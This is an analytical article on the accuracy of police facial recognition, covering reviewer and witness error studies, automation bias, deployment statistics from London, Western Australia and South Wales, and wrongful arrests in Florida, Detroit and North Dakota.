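A police force that lowered its threshold to make its reviewers look more effective would therefore let through many more false matches. The paper could encourage this mistake where it describes reviewers' detection rate as dropping by more than half. By its own figures, detection fell only from 91.5% to 79%, while the share of false matches that reviewers missed more than doubled.

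Lowering the threshold doesn't make the closest lookalike easier to reject. In a gallery of a million strangers, the most similar one will typically score about as high as the threshold that allows one false match in a million comparisons. He will be at the top of the list whether the threshold is strict, lenient or absent. Searches of national databases can therefore give reviewers harder pairs than any in this experiment, and the researchers expect people to do worse on them.

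The four algorithms were about equally accurate, but they differed in how hard their mistakes were to spot. Judging from the published figures, volunteers accepted about 17% of the false matches in the highest band from two of the algorithms and 29% from the worst. Edakoth and colleagues suggest that buyers should consider this difference when choosing software. That seems sensible in principle, but each percentage comes from only three pairs of faces. About 200 people judged each set, which is enough to show how confusing those three pairs are, but not whether the algorithm's other mistakes are equally confusing.

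The volunteers worked with evenly lit, front-facing portraits and saw no score or verdict from the software. Police reviewers often have a much worse probe image and know the software's result. Trained examiners would probably do better than the volunteers, so the experiment cannot give an error rate for any particular police unit.

### Longer lists and newer software

The Major Cities Chiefs Association recommends long candidate lists when time allows. A longer list is more likely to include the right person, but it also gives the examiner more strangers to choose from. *What Happens to Accuracy When Photo Lineups Contain Non-Mated Rank-One Images* (Argueta, Bowyer and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2018 experiment in which Heyer and colleagues gave Australian government face examiners lists of 10, 50 and 100 candidates. With longer lists, the examiners picked more wrong people and found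 the right one less often. Police lists can be even longer, and in one Michigan case the examiner chose the ninth candidate on a list of 243.

More accurate software can also make the examiner's task harder. In a 2024 study described by Argueta and colleagues, Clothier and colleagues compared candidate lists from older and newer software. The newer software was more accurate, but the strangers it returned looked more like the person in the probe image. People reviewing its lists were worse at finding the right person and at recognizing when that person was not on the list.

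Police still have reasons to adopt newer software. It can rank the right person first more often, and with a suitable threshold it may return no strangers at all, as Idemia's did in the British laboratory test. The danger arises if police switch software but still take the top 20 or 50 faces regardless of score, because the examiner would then see closer lookalikes whenever the person sought was not in the gallery. A force that has measured its examiners' accuracy with the old software would need to measure it again with the new.

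### What reviewers see besides the faces

Besides the two faces, reviewers often see other information on the screen, such as a score, a rank or a verdict from the system. People tend to defer to such output even when the output is wrong, which psychologists call automation bias.

In *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task*, Hua, Hancock and Carragher (2025) asked 129 people to judge each pair of faces twice. Participants saw a pair for two, five or ten seconds and gave an answer. They then saw the verdict of a simulated recognition system, which they knew to be right 92.3% of the time, and could change their answer. Seeing the verdicts raised their accuracy from 65.3% to 78.9%. Copying every verdict would have given them 92.3%, so they must have rejected many correct ones.

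On pairs the system got wrong, its advice reduced people's accuracy by 31% from the starting level after ten seconds' viewing, and by about 45% after two or five seconds. The difference between viewing times was not statistically significant, but the system made only two errors in each condition, so the experiment could easily have missed a real difference. An officer who has just received a live camera alert is closer to the two-second condition than an examiner at a desk is.

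People do not reliably catch even obvious mistakes by facial recognition systems. In Carragher and Hancock (2022), *Simulated AFRS as decision-aids in face matching*, the simulated system made errors only on face pairs that more than 89% of people had judged correctly without help, yet participants often failed to correct them. In *Trust in automation*, participants who trusted the system more benefited more from its help, as expected when the help is usually right.

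The average improvement can be misleading for police searches. If the person sought is not in the gallery, every candidate is wrong, however accurate the software was in testing, and the reviewer should reject them all. The results relevant to wrongful arrests are therefore those for cases where the software was wrong, and in those cases its advice made reviewers' decisions worse.

The way the software presents its result also affects people's judgments. Mueller, Hancock and colleagues (2024), in *Automated face recognition assists with low‐prevalence face identity mismatches*, compared showing people a similarity score with showing them only a verdict of match or no match. Overall accuracy was the same, but the verdict alone made people more inclined to answer "match" and overconfident about difficult pairs.

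Stewart and Kukucka tested the effects of confidence scores and background information in a setup closer to a candidate list. They showed 149 people a probe image from a real investigation beside three lookalikes, none of them the perpetrator. In one task, they randomly assigned the lookalikes confidence scores of 98, 90 and 84. Participants rated the face with the highest score as most similar to the probe image, giving it an average of 4.2 out of 7, compared with 3.2 for the face with the lowest score. But the scores did not affect whom participants identified. Among those who picked someone, about a third chose the face with the highest score, and the other two faces each received a similar share.

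In the other task, the researchers randomly described one candidate as having committed similar crimes, another as already in prison at the time of the crime and the third as a former member of the Coast Guard. These descriptions did affect the choices, with 51% going to the supposed repeat offender, 26% to the prisoner and 23% to the veteran.

The experiment therefore supports hiding criminal records from reviewers more strongly than it supports hiding scores. It can't show which kind of information biases reviewers more, because the faces in the score task were all white and those in the biography task were all black. Most participants also failed the attention check, which may have weakened both effects. Fingerprint research provides better evidence about the effect of rank. Stewart and Kukucka cite a study in which Dror and colleagues shuffled the results of fingerprint searches before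 giving them to examiners. The examiners spent longer on whichever print was at the top and more often declared it a match.

A colleague's opinion can have a similar influence. Curley, Breese and colleagues (2025), in *The effects of contextual bias on face recognition decisions*, showed 195 people short corridor videos and then asked whether a face matched the person they had seen. Before some answers, participants read the decision of someone described as having exceptional face recognition ability. When this supposed expert correctly reported a match, participants were quicker, more confident and more accurate. Those with better face recognition ability were no less open to influence, although only one participant qualified as a "super-recognizer". This supports having a second examiner repeat the search instead of just reading the first examiner's report.

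Stewart and Kukucka recommend removing criminal histories, hiding the scores, shuffling the candidates and having a second person review the images without knowing the first person's answer. Hiding the scores permanently would waste some useful information. They also describe a compromise in which the reviewer records a decision, then sees the score and documents any change.

Stewart and Kukucka add that a candidate list resembles a lineup in which everyone is a suspect. If an examiner wrongly picks someone from it, nothing reveals the mistake. Adding faces of people who could not have committed the crime, such as people who died before it, would expose some of these errors and let a police force estimate how often its examiners make them. Stewart and Kukucka took these ideas from other forensic work and did not test them in their experiment.

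### Lineups built around a search result

If the examiner wrongly approves a candidate, a witness may be the next person to check the match. Argueta and colleagues tested whether witnesses are more likely to pick an innocent person when police found that person by searching a larger gallery.

In one experiment, 104 students at the University of Notre Dame viewed police booking photographs of black men. Each student studied a photograph of a target, then sorted eight more pictures into four of him and four of other men, repeating the task until the piles were right. After a one-minute break, the student saw six lineup photographs one at a time and said whether each showed the target. Students who picked someone rated their confidence from 1 to 10.

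Some lineups contained the target and five fillers. In the others, the researchers kept the same fillers but replaced the target with the top-ranked stranger from a gallery of 500, 5,000 or about 24,000 images, so the right response was to pick nobody.

| Person in the suspect's place | Students who picked him | Students who picked a filler | Students who picked nobody |
|---|---|---|---|
| The target himself | 54.9% | 14.7% | 30.4% |
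| Top-ranked stranger from 500 images | 8.2% | 32.2% | 59.6% |
| Top-ranked stranger from 5,000 images | 8.7% | 34.1% | 57.2% |
| Top-ranked stranger from 24,000 images | 20.2% | 42.3% | 37.5% |

Students were more than twice as likely to pick the stranger from the largest gallery as the stranger from either smaller one, and both differences were statistically significant. The difference between the two smaller galleries, which had 500 and 5,000 images, was negligible.

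The choice of fillers may explain why the smaller galleries made so little difference. The fillers were the faces ranked 21st to 25th in the gallery of 5,000. An innocent suspect who was the top match out of 500 would typically rank around tenth out of 5,000, so he was only a slightly better match than the fillers. Students picked him 8.2% of the time and the average filler 6.4%. With the largest gallery, they picked the innocent suspect 20.2% of the time and the average filler 8.5%. In a fair lineup, an innocent suspect should be picked no more often than the average filler, so this lineup was clearly unfair to him.

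Argueta and colleagues also conclude that larger galleries make witnesses more confident in their mistakes, but their evidence is weak. Average confidence was 5.8 with the gallery of 500, 5.4 with 5,000 and 6.2 with 24,000, so it did not rise steadily with gallery size. The largest gallery differed significantly from the middle one (*p* = 0.012) but not from the smallest (*p* = 0.205). These averages also include students who picked fillers, so they do not measure how confident students were when they picked the lookalike.

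The jump in mistaken picks is better supported, but the experiment used only eight targets, and a few unusually close lookalikes could have produced much of it. The researchers introduced the largest gallery only in a second phase, when they also replaced two of the six original targets. The number of lineups implies that about half the students took part in that phase. The published comparison combines results for the smaller galleries from both phases, so some of the difference could come from the change of faces or students. Comparing the three galleries within the second phase alone would largely solve this problem. The statistical tests also appear to overstate the certainty of the result by treating every lineup as a separate observation, although each student saw six lineups and the same few targets recurred.

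It is also unclear how well the findings apply to other faces and to real witnesses. All the targets were black men, and the researchers did not record the students' race, so they could not examine whether people had more trouble telling apart faces of another race. The students had studied clear photographs for several minutes and saw the lineup almost immediately afterwards. A witness who glimpsed a robber weeks earlier has a much vaguer memory to compare with a lookalike.

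Argueta and colleagues expect the problem to be worse in practice, because real galleries are far larger than 24,000 images and contain closer lookalikes. That is plausible, but real probe images could also lessen the problem. If the software searches with a blurred frame, the stranger it ranks first may look more like the blurred image than like the robber, and may not seem familiar to the witness.

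The experiment also put the top-ranked face into the lineup without review by an examiner. The researchers doubt that an examiner would change the overall result, because a larger gallery makes all the leading candidates look more like the probe image. An examiner could prevent the lineup by rejecting every candidate, but could also make it even less fair by choosing the closest lookalike.

### Why a lineup choice is not independent corroboration

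The software and the witness are not two separate sources, because both respond to how much the suspect looks like the offender. How much a witness's choice should count depends on how often witnesses pick guilty suspects compared with innocent ones:

odds of guilt after the choice = odds before × *P*(witness picks him if guilty) / *P*(witness picks him if innocent)

An innocent man found through a face search is in the lineup because he looks like the offender. If police suspected him for another reason, such as his wallet being found near the scene, he would look like the offender only by coincidence. A witness is therefore more likely to pick him after a face search, so the witness's choice is weaker evidence of guilt.

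The figures from Argueta and colleagues give a rough idea of the difference. Students picked the target 54.9% of the time and the lookalike from the smallest gallery 8.2% of the time, a ratio of 6.7. With the largest gallery, the ratio falls to 2.7. If a suspect had a 50% chance of being guilty before the lineup, a witness's pick would raise it to 87% with the smallest gallery and 73% with the largest. A candidate who started with a one-in-39 chance, as in the earlier example of a national gallery, would have only about a 7% chance after being picked, at the ratio of 2.7.

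If several victims pick the same man, the identification is less likely to be the result of one person's poor memory. But if he closely resembles the robber, they could all make the same mistake.

The witness may also be a less accurate judge than the software. Kleider-Offutt, Stevens and colleagues (2024), in *Application of artificial intelligence to eyewitness identification*, showed 237 people videos of real crimes and asked them to find the perpetrator in a lineup. They also had FaceNet, an open-source recognition system, compare frames from the videos with the lineup photographs. FaceNet distinguished guilty suspects from innocent ones better than the witnesses did, whether or not the footage was clear. It compared only a handful of faces, so the result doesn't show that it would be reliable with a gallery of millions. But the result is a reason not to expect a witness to correct the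 software when it picks a close lookalike.

Fillers normally protect an innocent suspect because they give an unsure witness other people to choose. *Does visual attention to diagnostic facial features predict eyewitness identification accuracy?* describes picking a filler as relatively harmless, since police know the filler is innocent, whereas picking an innocent suspect can lead to a prosecution. The protection weakens when the suspect matches the offender's face but the fillers match only a general description. Police could use closer lookalikes as fillers, but witnesses might then pick a filler even when the offender is in the lineup.

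*Expert Report of Dr. Margaret Bull Kovera* (2024) describes a lineup of this kind in a Detroit theft case. A detective submitted a security-camera still for a facial recognition search, although a hat partly hid the man's face and left it badly lit. The search returned Robert Williams, and the detective built a photo lineup with him as the suspect.

The American Psychological Association's guidelines, which Argueta and colleagues quote, say that police should have evidence-based grounds to suspect someone of the specific crime before they put that person in a lineup. Indiana now requires such evidence to come from something other than the face search. Looking for that evidence could also clear an innocent lookalike before a witness sees his photograph.

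## Records from police deployments

Police using live facial recognition find out who someone is only if they stop that person and check. Their records can therefore be used to count wrong alerts fairly well, but not the wanted people the software missed. The records also show how the technology performs on ordinary crowds, which tests with posed photographs cannot show.

### Live cameras in Britain

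London's Metropolitan Police is the main British user of live facial recognition (LFR). *Report calls for national police LFR coordination capability* (Jacques, 2025) gives a consultancy's totals for England and Wales. By late September 2025, ten forces had scanned 13.3 million faces and taken enforcement action 2,655 times. About half of those actions were arrests by the Metropolitan Police.

The Metropolitan Police's *MPS LFR Deployments 2026* (2026) lists 295 deployments between 6 January and 16 October. It gives no totals, but the rows add up to about 4.65 million faces, roughly as many as all forces together scanned in 2024. The software raised 2,878 alerts, and the force confirmed 17 of them as false. Officers made 1,496 arrests and took no action 1,051 times.

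Police can take no action after a correct alert because watchlists include people they want to check on, such as sex offenders living under court orders, as well as people they want to arrest. In *The Met Police’s use of live facial recognition branded “chilling” by campaigners*, the campaign group Big Brother Watch objected that most people flagged in an earlier year were not wanted for arrest. In the 2026 figures, slightly more than half of alerts ended in an arrest. The figures do not separate routine checks from other possible reasons for taking no action, such as an out-of-date watchlist entry.

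The count of 17 also depends on how the force classifies doubtful cases. It labels another 49 alerts "true" but "unconfirmed", which suggests that officers thought the match was right but never established who the person was. The table also has a column for unconfirmed false alerts, but the force recorded none. If all 49 were mistakes, one alert in 44 was false, compared with one in 169 if none were.

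The list also has some clerical errors. For a deployment in Uxbridge on 1 October, it gives the false alert rate as 0.00008%, but one false alert among 12,308 faces is a rate of 0.008%.

False alerts were once far more common. The Verge Today's *South wales police automated facial recognition false positives privacy security* reports that 2,451 of the 2,685 alerts (91%) at 15 early South Wales events were false. South East Londoner reports that the proportion of false alerts in London fell from 87.5% in 2020 to 0.56% in 2025.

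The fall in false alerts is probably due partly to smaller watchlists as well as better software. The early South Wales system searched a database of 500,000 images, while London's watchlists now have about 18,000 entries. At the same false match rate, the shorter list would produce about one twenty-eighth as many false alerts.

The Metropolitan Police reports in *Live Facial Recognition helping to make the capital safer* (2025) that its system wrongly flagged ten people between September 2024 and September 2025. Officers did not stop four of them and spoke to each of the other six for under five minutes. The force says in *Met makes one arrest every 35 minutes during live facial recognition pilot* that it has never arrested anyone because of a false alert.

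### The Western Australia trial and its two error rates

Police in Western Australia trialled live facial recognition from 22 June to 31 October 2026, deploying it 100 times at 43 places. WA Police's *Live Facial Recognition Technology* (2026) reports that the cameras scanned 1,380,882 faces and raised 292 alerts, nine of them incorrect. Police made 122 arrests, identified and spoke to 146 registered sex offenders, and identified ten people whose welfare they wanted to check. These outcomes and the nine errors total 287, so at least five alerts have no published outcome.

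The police divided the nine errors by the number of faces and announced an error rate of 0.00065%, or one per 153,000 faces. Dividing the nine errors by the number of alerts gives 3.1%, or one in 32 alerts. Both calculations are correct, but the second rate is about 4,700 times the first.

Dividing false alerts by the number of faces scanned gives a shopper's risk of a false alert on one walk past the cameras. An officer deciding how far to trust an alert needs the share of alerts that are false.

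The error rate per face scanned can make a poor system look excellent, because nearly everyone who passes the cameras is neither on the list nor similar enough to anyone on it to cause an alert. If there had been 283 false alerts, as many as there were correct ones, half of all alerts would have been wrong, but police could still have announced an error rate of 0.02%.

The share of alerts that are false depends on how many people on the list walk past. At the Perth Royal Show, the cameras scanned 223,749 faces and raised 15 alerts. At the trial's average rate of false alerts per face, one or two of those alerts would be false. That would be about 10%, roughly three times the share in the trial as a whole.

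| Deployments | Faces scanned | Alerts | False alerts | Faces per false alert | Share of alerts that were false |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| London, September 2024 to September 2025 | over 3 million | 2,077 | 10 | over 300,000 | 0.5% |
| London, January to October 2026 | about 4.65 million | 2,878 | 17 | about 274,000 | 0.6% |
| Western Australia, June to October 2026 | 1,380,882 | 292 | 9 | about 153,000 | 3.1% |

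The alert total for the earlier London year comes from Jacques (2025), in *LFR helping to make the capital safer, according to new report*.

Western Australia had more false alerts per face than London, although its watchlist was less than half as long, with about 8,000 people according to AAP's *AI-assisted face scanning tech nabbing wanted people*. Differences in the threshold, the cameras or how each force counts errors could explain this, and with only nine errors, chance may have played a part.

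Bot Mutiny's *WA Police Facial Recognition Trial* (2026) reports that Civil Liberties Australia disputes how police calculated the error rate. The police commissioner, Col Blanch, said that the nine false alerts led to no arrests but that each led to an interaction with the person flagged. Officers were supposed to compare the images before approaching anyone. Either they rejected none of the false alerts at that stage, or the police left the rejected ones out of the count.

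### People the cameras miss

For a live camera, the false negative identification rate, or miss rate for short, is

miss rate = 1 − (correct alerts / people on the list who walked past)

Western Australia's records show 283 correct alerts, but nobody knows how many people on the list walked past the cameras. The cameras missed 19% of them if there were 350, and 72% if there were 1,000. These percentages are based on counting each alert as a different person, although someone who passed twice could have caused two alerts.

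WA Police say they set a conservative threshold to minimise incorrect alerts. That also makes the software more likely to miss people, so a very low false alert rate does not by itself show that a system is good at finding them. Biometric Update's *London police says facial recognition contributed to murder rate drop* reports that Sussex Police called its cameras "100 percent" accurate after 61 alerts, all of them correct. That figure does not count people the cameras missed, and 61 correct alerts in a row are compatible with a true error rate of about 5% per alert.

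A police force could measure its miss rate by adding volunteers' photographs to a watchlist and sending them past the cameras in a normal crowd. It would need enough volunteers from each ethnic group to find out whether the software misses some groups more than others.

Essex Police's live facial recognition produced one false alert among 383,356 faces, according to Biometric Update's *Essex Police reveal impressive accuracy of LFR from Corsight, Digital Barriers* (2025). Despite this low count, the force later paused its deployments because of possible accuracy and bias risks, as the ICO's *Why data protection lies at the heart of responsible police use* (2026) confirms.

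### The ethnicity of people wrongly flagged

Eight of the ten people wrongly flagged in London between September 2024 and September 2025 were black. According to the BBC's *No arrests from false facial recognition alerts*, the Metropolitan Police said the sample was very small and that any demographic imbalances were not statistically significant.

Whether that is right depends on how many of the people at risk of a false alert were black. If half were, at least eight of ten false alerts would involve black people by chance about once in 18 times, just short of the usual standard for statistical significance. If 30% were, it would happen about once in 630 times. The true share is not recorded, because the system immediately deletes passers-by's biometric data.

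South East Londoner found that almost half of the 2025 deployments were in wards where the black share of the population was above the London average. Big Brother Watch's investigations lead told the outlet that watchlists also disproportionately target ethnic minorities. Because most false matches are between people of similar origin, the choice of locations and the makeup of the watchlists would both produce more false alerts for minorities even if the software treated everyone equally.

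The ten cases therefore cannot show whether the software, the locations or the watchlists caused the imbalance. With so few cases, the lack of a statistically significant result is also weak evidence of fairness. Adding the 17 wrongly flagged people from the 2026 deployment list would make the sample more informative, but the list does not give their ethnicity.

### Phone checks in South Wales

Officers choose whose face to scan in phone checks, so the records can reveal bias in that choice. Bot Mutiny's *South Wales Police Face Scans* (2026) describes figures that Big Brother Watch obtained through a freedom of information request. South Wales officers scanned 257 adults and 14 children in 2025, including two children under ten. More than half the scans were of people who were suspected of a crime, unlawfully at large or breaching bail.

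People from ethnic minorities were 24% of those scanned but about 7% of the local population, so they were about four times as likely as white people to be scanned. They make up 11% of arrests in the area, and the disparity is still about two and a half times when measured against arrests. Police might consider this a fairer comparison because it uses the people they deal with instead of all residents. With 271 people scanned, this disparity is far too large to be chance.

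Arrests are an imperfect comparison because they also depend on police decisions, and officers may use the app mostly in situations that rarely end in arrest. South Wales Police said the figures raise "concerns about disproportionality" and that it is reviewing its approach. A count by ethnicity of the scans that correctly identified someone would help the force find the cause. If officers scanned minorities on weaker grounds, more of those scans might prove unnecessary.

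### Retrospective searches

Police have published much less about what happens after retrospective searches. British forces ran 252,798 of them in 2024. *Facial recognition technology* (2026), by CaraComp, a company that sells face comparison software, links a later figure of 291,341 searches to the November 2026 police inspection. These totals do not show how many searches gave detectives a useful lead, or how many leads pointed to the wrong person.

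At this volume, a small error rate would affect many people. If 1% of the 2024 searches had led officers to investigate someone innocent, there would have been about 2,500 such investigations. The real rate could be much lower or higher.

Biometric Update's *UK police urged to increase use of FRT* (2025) reports that the police inspectorate told forces to "fully exploit" facial recognition and to search available databases before closing any investigation. Bot Mutiny's *UK Facial Recognition Wrongful Arrest Risk, HMICFRS* (2026) reports that a later inspection by the inspectorate found that some investigators did not know that a match was intelligence and not evidence, and some did too little to corroborate possible matches. It also found that, in a small number of cases, officers relied on results so heavily that they took inappropriate investigative action.

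Infosecurity Magazine's *ICO Urges Police to Improve Data Governance in Facial Recognition Rollouts* reports that the data protection regulator found better compliance in live use of facial recognition than in retrospective use. The regulator asked forces to record more clearly what personal information they use, where it comes from and who they share it with.

To measure the value of retrospective searches, a force would have to follow each one from the probe image to the end of the case. It would record whether the examiner reported a lead, what independent evidence detectives found and whether that evidence supported the match. A charge or conviction alone would not prove the match correct, because the case might rest on a witness who picked the same lookalike. Detectives would also need to record the leads they dropped, since those probably include many of the false matches.

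The United States has no national count of facial recognition searches and their outcomes, so nobody can calculate an error rate from the known wrongful arrests. The small number of known cases could mean that serious mistakes are rare or that most of them never become public.

### Arrests, crime rates and cost

Police have used live facial recognition to find people who had avoided them for years. At the 2025 Notting Hill Carnival in London, the cameras picked out someone wanted since October 2015 for harassing a woman. In Lewisham, an alert led officers to check on a registered sex offender, who was hiding his browsing history in breach of a court order. He received a 20-month prison sentence.

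These examples come from the Metropolitan Police. The force also reports that over a quarter of its 962 arrests using live facial recognition between September 2024 and September 2025 involved violence against women and girls, including suspected rape and strangulation. By then, its live cameras had contributed to more than 1,400 arrests, and more than 1,000 of the people arrested had been charged or cautioned.

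These results are good evidence that the cameras find people police are looking for. They are weaker evidence of how many arrests depended on the cameras. Someone who had avoided arrest for ten years would probably have stayed free without the camera, but if someone had been wanted for only ten days, police might have found them at home the following week. The force could make its case more convincing by publishing how long each arrested person had been wanted and what officers had already done to find them.

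Results also vary greatly between deployments. Liang (2026), in *London expands LFR despite weak results from rail trial*, reports that London's rail police spent £320,000 and scanned more than 500,000 faces in a trial that produced one false match and no arrests directly from facial recognition. At the Metropolitan Police's 2026 average of one arrest per 3,100 faces, the same number of scans would have led to about 160 arrests. Differences in watchlists and locations may explain much of the gap.

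South Wales Police has spent more than £3.5 million on facial recognition since 2017 and made 93 arrests with it, according to Biometric Update's *Facial recognition cost, false alerts for Wales police falling over time*. That is about £38,000 per arrest, although early investment raises the average. The force spent £1.1 million in 2017 and just over £188,000 in 2024.

Garbett (2026), in *The unchecked expansion of live facial recognition technology in London*, argues that unless the Metropolitan Police publish the technology's full cost, they cannot prove it improves public safety more than the alternatives. Cost does matter, since the same money could pay for detectives to look for wanted people, but a fair comparison would also need to show how many they would find.

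The evidence that live cameras reduce crime is weaker than the evidence that they lead to arrests. The Metropolitan Police tested fixed cameras at both ends of Croydon's high street from October 2025 to March 2026. Police Professional's *MPS plans static LFR rollout in the West End* (2026) reports 173 arrests and one false alert in 24 operations, during which more than 470,000 people passed the cameras. The force says crime fell by 10.5% compared with the same period a year earlier.

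Comparing the same months in two years removes most seasonal effects, but it doesn't rule out other explanations. Crime may have been falling across London anyway. Police often put cameras where crime has recently been high, and a more normal year tends to follow an unusually bad one. The cameras also operated only when officers were on the street, and their presence alone could have deterred crime.

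A comparison with similar high streets would deal with some of these problems. If crime in those places had fallen by 8%, the Croydon operations could account for at most about 2.5 percentage points of the fall there. The comparison still would not separate the effect of the cameras from that of the extra officers. To do that, police would need to send the same number of officers to some streets without cameras.

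Of the offences linked to the arrests, 61% had taken place in Croydon. Police Professional suggests this means the cameras targeted local crime instead of displacing offenders, but those offences happened before the arrests. To test for displacement, police would have to measure whether crime rose in nearby areas after the cameras arrived. When Statewatch asked about the pilot, the force said it would include the information in its next annual report on live facial recognition.

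London police also say that facial recognition contributed to a fall in the city's murder rate, Biometric Update reports. Arresting violent people could plausibly prevent some murders, but many other factors affect a citywide rate, so the fall alone cannot show how much the cameras contributed.

The Metropolitan Police could get better evidence of how facial recognition cameras affect crime from the deployments it already makes. It returns to many of the same streets and rarely has enough vans to cover them all at once. If it chose some dates and locations by lottery, it could compare crime on streets that got the cameras with crime on equally eligible streets that did not.

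## Documented wrongful arrests

In experiments, reviewers and witnesses often accept a lookalike, but the experiments do not show what police do next. The best evidence on that comes from lawsuits by people arrested on a false match, because lawsuits make officers' notes, emails and warrant applications public. However, the complaint that begins a lawsuit gives only the plaintiff's side. Prosecutors dropped the charges in all four American cases detailed below, but that does not settle who was at fault or whether anyone broke the law.

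### Robert Dillon in Florida

Shortly before midnight on 2 November 2023, a man in a McDonald's in Jacksonville Beach, Florida, repeatedly asked a girl under twelve to leave with him. She refused and called her mother, and he left. Police eventually arrested Robert Dillon, a commercial crabber who lived in Fort Myers, more than 300 miles away. The *First Amended Complaint* (2026) from the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), which represents Dillon, gives his account of the investigation.

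The morning after the incident, an officer viewed the restaurant's security footage and took two pictures with his phone. The complaint alleges that he photographed the computer screen, and that police later used these pictures as the probe images instead of exporting frames from the video. It makes both claims "upon information and belief", a phrase lawyers use for things they believe but cannot yet prove. If the claims are right, screen glare and lost detail degraded an image in which the man's face was already partly in shadow and turned away from the camera.

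The lead investigator searched local arrest photographs and the county's sex offender registry and found no suspect. The restaurant manager told him the man was a "regular customer" whom she had seen several times. On 27 November he sent the pictures to nearby police agencies, and a sergeant at the Jacksonville Sheriff's Office ran them through a facial recognition program. According to the investigator's notes, the sergeant reported that Dillon was "a 93% match on facial features".

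That number is a similarity score, not a 93% chance that Dillon was the man. To interpret it, the investigator needed to know the quality of the probe image and the other candidates' scores. If the next person on the list had scored 92, a score of 93 would have meant little. The complaint alleges that the sergeant passed on none of this and did not warn that the result was only a lead.

It is not certain which gallery he searched. The ACLU's *Florida Man Sues Police Over Wrongful Arrest* (2026) says it was the statewide system run by the Pinellas County Sheriff's Office, which held more than 38.5 million images in 2022. The original complaint, ACLU of Florida's *Dillon v City of Jacksonville Beach Complaint* (2026), also named the Pinellas sheriff as a defendant. The amended version drops the sheriff and refers only to "an FRT database".

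The investigator called Dillon on the day he received the result. Dillon recalls telling him that he had never been to Jacksonville Beach, only passed the exit on the highway, and that he had a scar running from his hairline to his nose. He says the investigator replied, "I'm convinced it's you." The case file contains no record of the call, so this account rests on Dillon's memory.

On 10 January 2024, another officer showed the restaurant manager six photographs, first one at a time and then all together. She picked Dillon and wrote that she was 100% sure. More than two months had passed since the incident, and she had been too busy that night to hear everything the man said to the girl. Police never showed photographs to the girl.

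The manager knew the man as a regular at the McDonald's, which made her a potentially good witness. It also made Dillon an unlikely suspect, because he lived 300 miles away. The investigator could not sensibly rely on her recognition while ignoring how she knew the man.

The investigator had also asked for licence plate reader records for Dillon's two vehicles. An analyst found no sighting of either in the county from the day before the incident to the day after. This is weak evidence of innocence, because the readers do not cover every road and Dillon could have travelled in another car. But the check did not depend on his face, and it did not support the match.

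The file then has no entries for six months. On 31 July 2024 the investigator applied for an arrest warrant, and a judge signed it the next day. The application cited the 93% match and the manager's choice. According to the complaint, it left out:

- the licence plate search
- the manager's description of the man as a regular, and the distance to Dillon's home
- Dillon's denial and his scar
- the poor quality of the probe image
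- the police department's own rule that facial recognition results are only leads.

According to the complaint, no reasonable magistrate would have approved the warrant if this information had been included. The complaint also alleges that the investigator left it out knowingly or recklessly, but the court has not ruled on that allegation.

Police may also have missed a way to find the real offender. The man collected food without ordering at the counter, so Dillon's lawyers believe he ordered online or through the restaurant's app. Such an order could have led police to a phone number or payment card. The complaint alleges that nobody asked McDonald's for the records or checked older footage for a clearer picture of the man, who was supposedly a regular customer.

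A sheriff's deputy arrested Dillon at home on 26 August 2024. Dillon spent the night in custody and had to borrow money and pledge the title to his truck to get out. Prosecutors dropped all charges on 24 October, 59 days after the arrest (69 according to the complaint). Dillon says he could not work for about a month, during the best part of the crab season, and that he now avoids talking to children in public.

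Jacksonville Beach police responded that prosecutors alone decide whether to go ahead with a warrant request. But prosecutors and judges depend on what the police tell them, and the complaint's main accusation is that the police told them too little. The Pinellas sheriff's office was more critical, saying the officer was wrong to find probable cause "solely" because Dillon's photograph had appeared in the search results. The officer also had the manager's identification, though, which made the case look stronger than it was.

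### Robert Williams and Porcha Woodruff in Detroit

Detroit police had made a similar mistake four years earlier. In October 2018 a man stole several watches from a Detroit shop, and police had a still from the shop's security camera searched against a state gallery of photographs. An examiner chose Robert Williams, whose photograph from an expired driving licence ranked ninth among 243 candidates. The still, described in the expert report on Williams's lineup, was dark and showed a man in a hat.

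The security contractor who picked Williams from that lineup had not seen the theft. She had only watched the same footage the software had used, so her choice added very little evidence to the search result. Police arrested Williams outside his home in January 2020, in front of his wife and daughters, and held him for about 30 hours. Prosecutors later dropped the case.

Porcha Woodruff's arrest in February 2023 is a harder case because the witness who identified her was the victim. A man had reported a robbery and carjacking, and a woman later returned his phone to a petrol station. Police ran a facial recognition search on an image of her from the station's camera, which led them to a 2015 arrest photograph of Woodruff. They used this photograph in a lineup, although a more recent licence photograph existed, and the victim picked Woodruff.

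Woodruff was eight months pregnant when police arrested her. In her lawsuit, she said the victim had never described a pregnant woman. She spent about 11 hours in custody, and prosecutors dropped the charges the following month. An officer who compared her with the footage could have noticed the mismatch immediately, but police already had a warrant by the time they met her.

### Angela Lipps in Tennessee and North Dakota

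Angela Lipps spent far longer in jail. In April and May 2025, someone used a fake US Army identity card to take thousands of dollars from banks in North Dakota. PPC Land's *AI facial recognition locked up the wrong woman for 5 months* reports that police in West Fargo ran a search with Clearview AI, whose gallery holds more than 60 billion images. The search suggested a woman with features similar to those of Lipps, a 50-year-old grandmother in Tennessee.

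The neighbouring Fargo police then took over. Their chief, Dave Zibolski, said they took "additional investigative steps independent of AI". According to the charging documents, a detective compared the result with Lipps's driving licence and social media photographs. That step used no AI, but it was still a comparison of faces, so if the software had found a close lookalike, the detective was likely to see the resemblance too.

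US marshals arrested Lipps at gunpoint on 14 July 2025 while she was babysitting four children, according to WITN's *Grandmother says she was wrongfully put in jail for a crime* (2026). PPC Land reports that nobody from the Fargo police had contacted her beforehand.

News reports differ on how long Lipps was in jail. Biometric Update's *US woman jailed 5 months after facial recognition mismatch, lax police work* gives five months, Reason's *Fargo Police Refuse To Apologize To Tennessee Grandma Jailed* (2026) nearly six, and ABC News' *Grandmother falsely accused of bank theft after alleged AI facial recognition match* (2026) six. The dates add up to 163 days, or about five months and ten days. Lipps spent 108 days in a Tennessee jail before officers took her to North Dakota at the end of October. FOX 9's *Tennessee grandmother jailed after AI facial recognition misidentifies her in fraud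 case* also reports the move. She left jail on 24 December, when the charges ended.

Police first interviewed her properly on 19 December, after 158 days. Her bank records showed that she was in Tennessee, more than 1,200 miles from Fargo, at the time of the frauds, and the case ended five days after the interview. Most of her time in jail was therefore due to the delay in checking her alibi.

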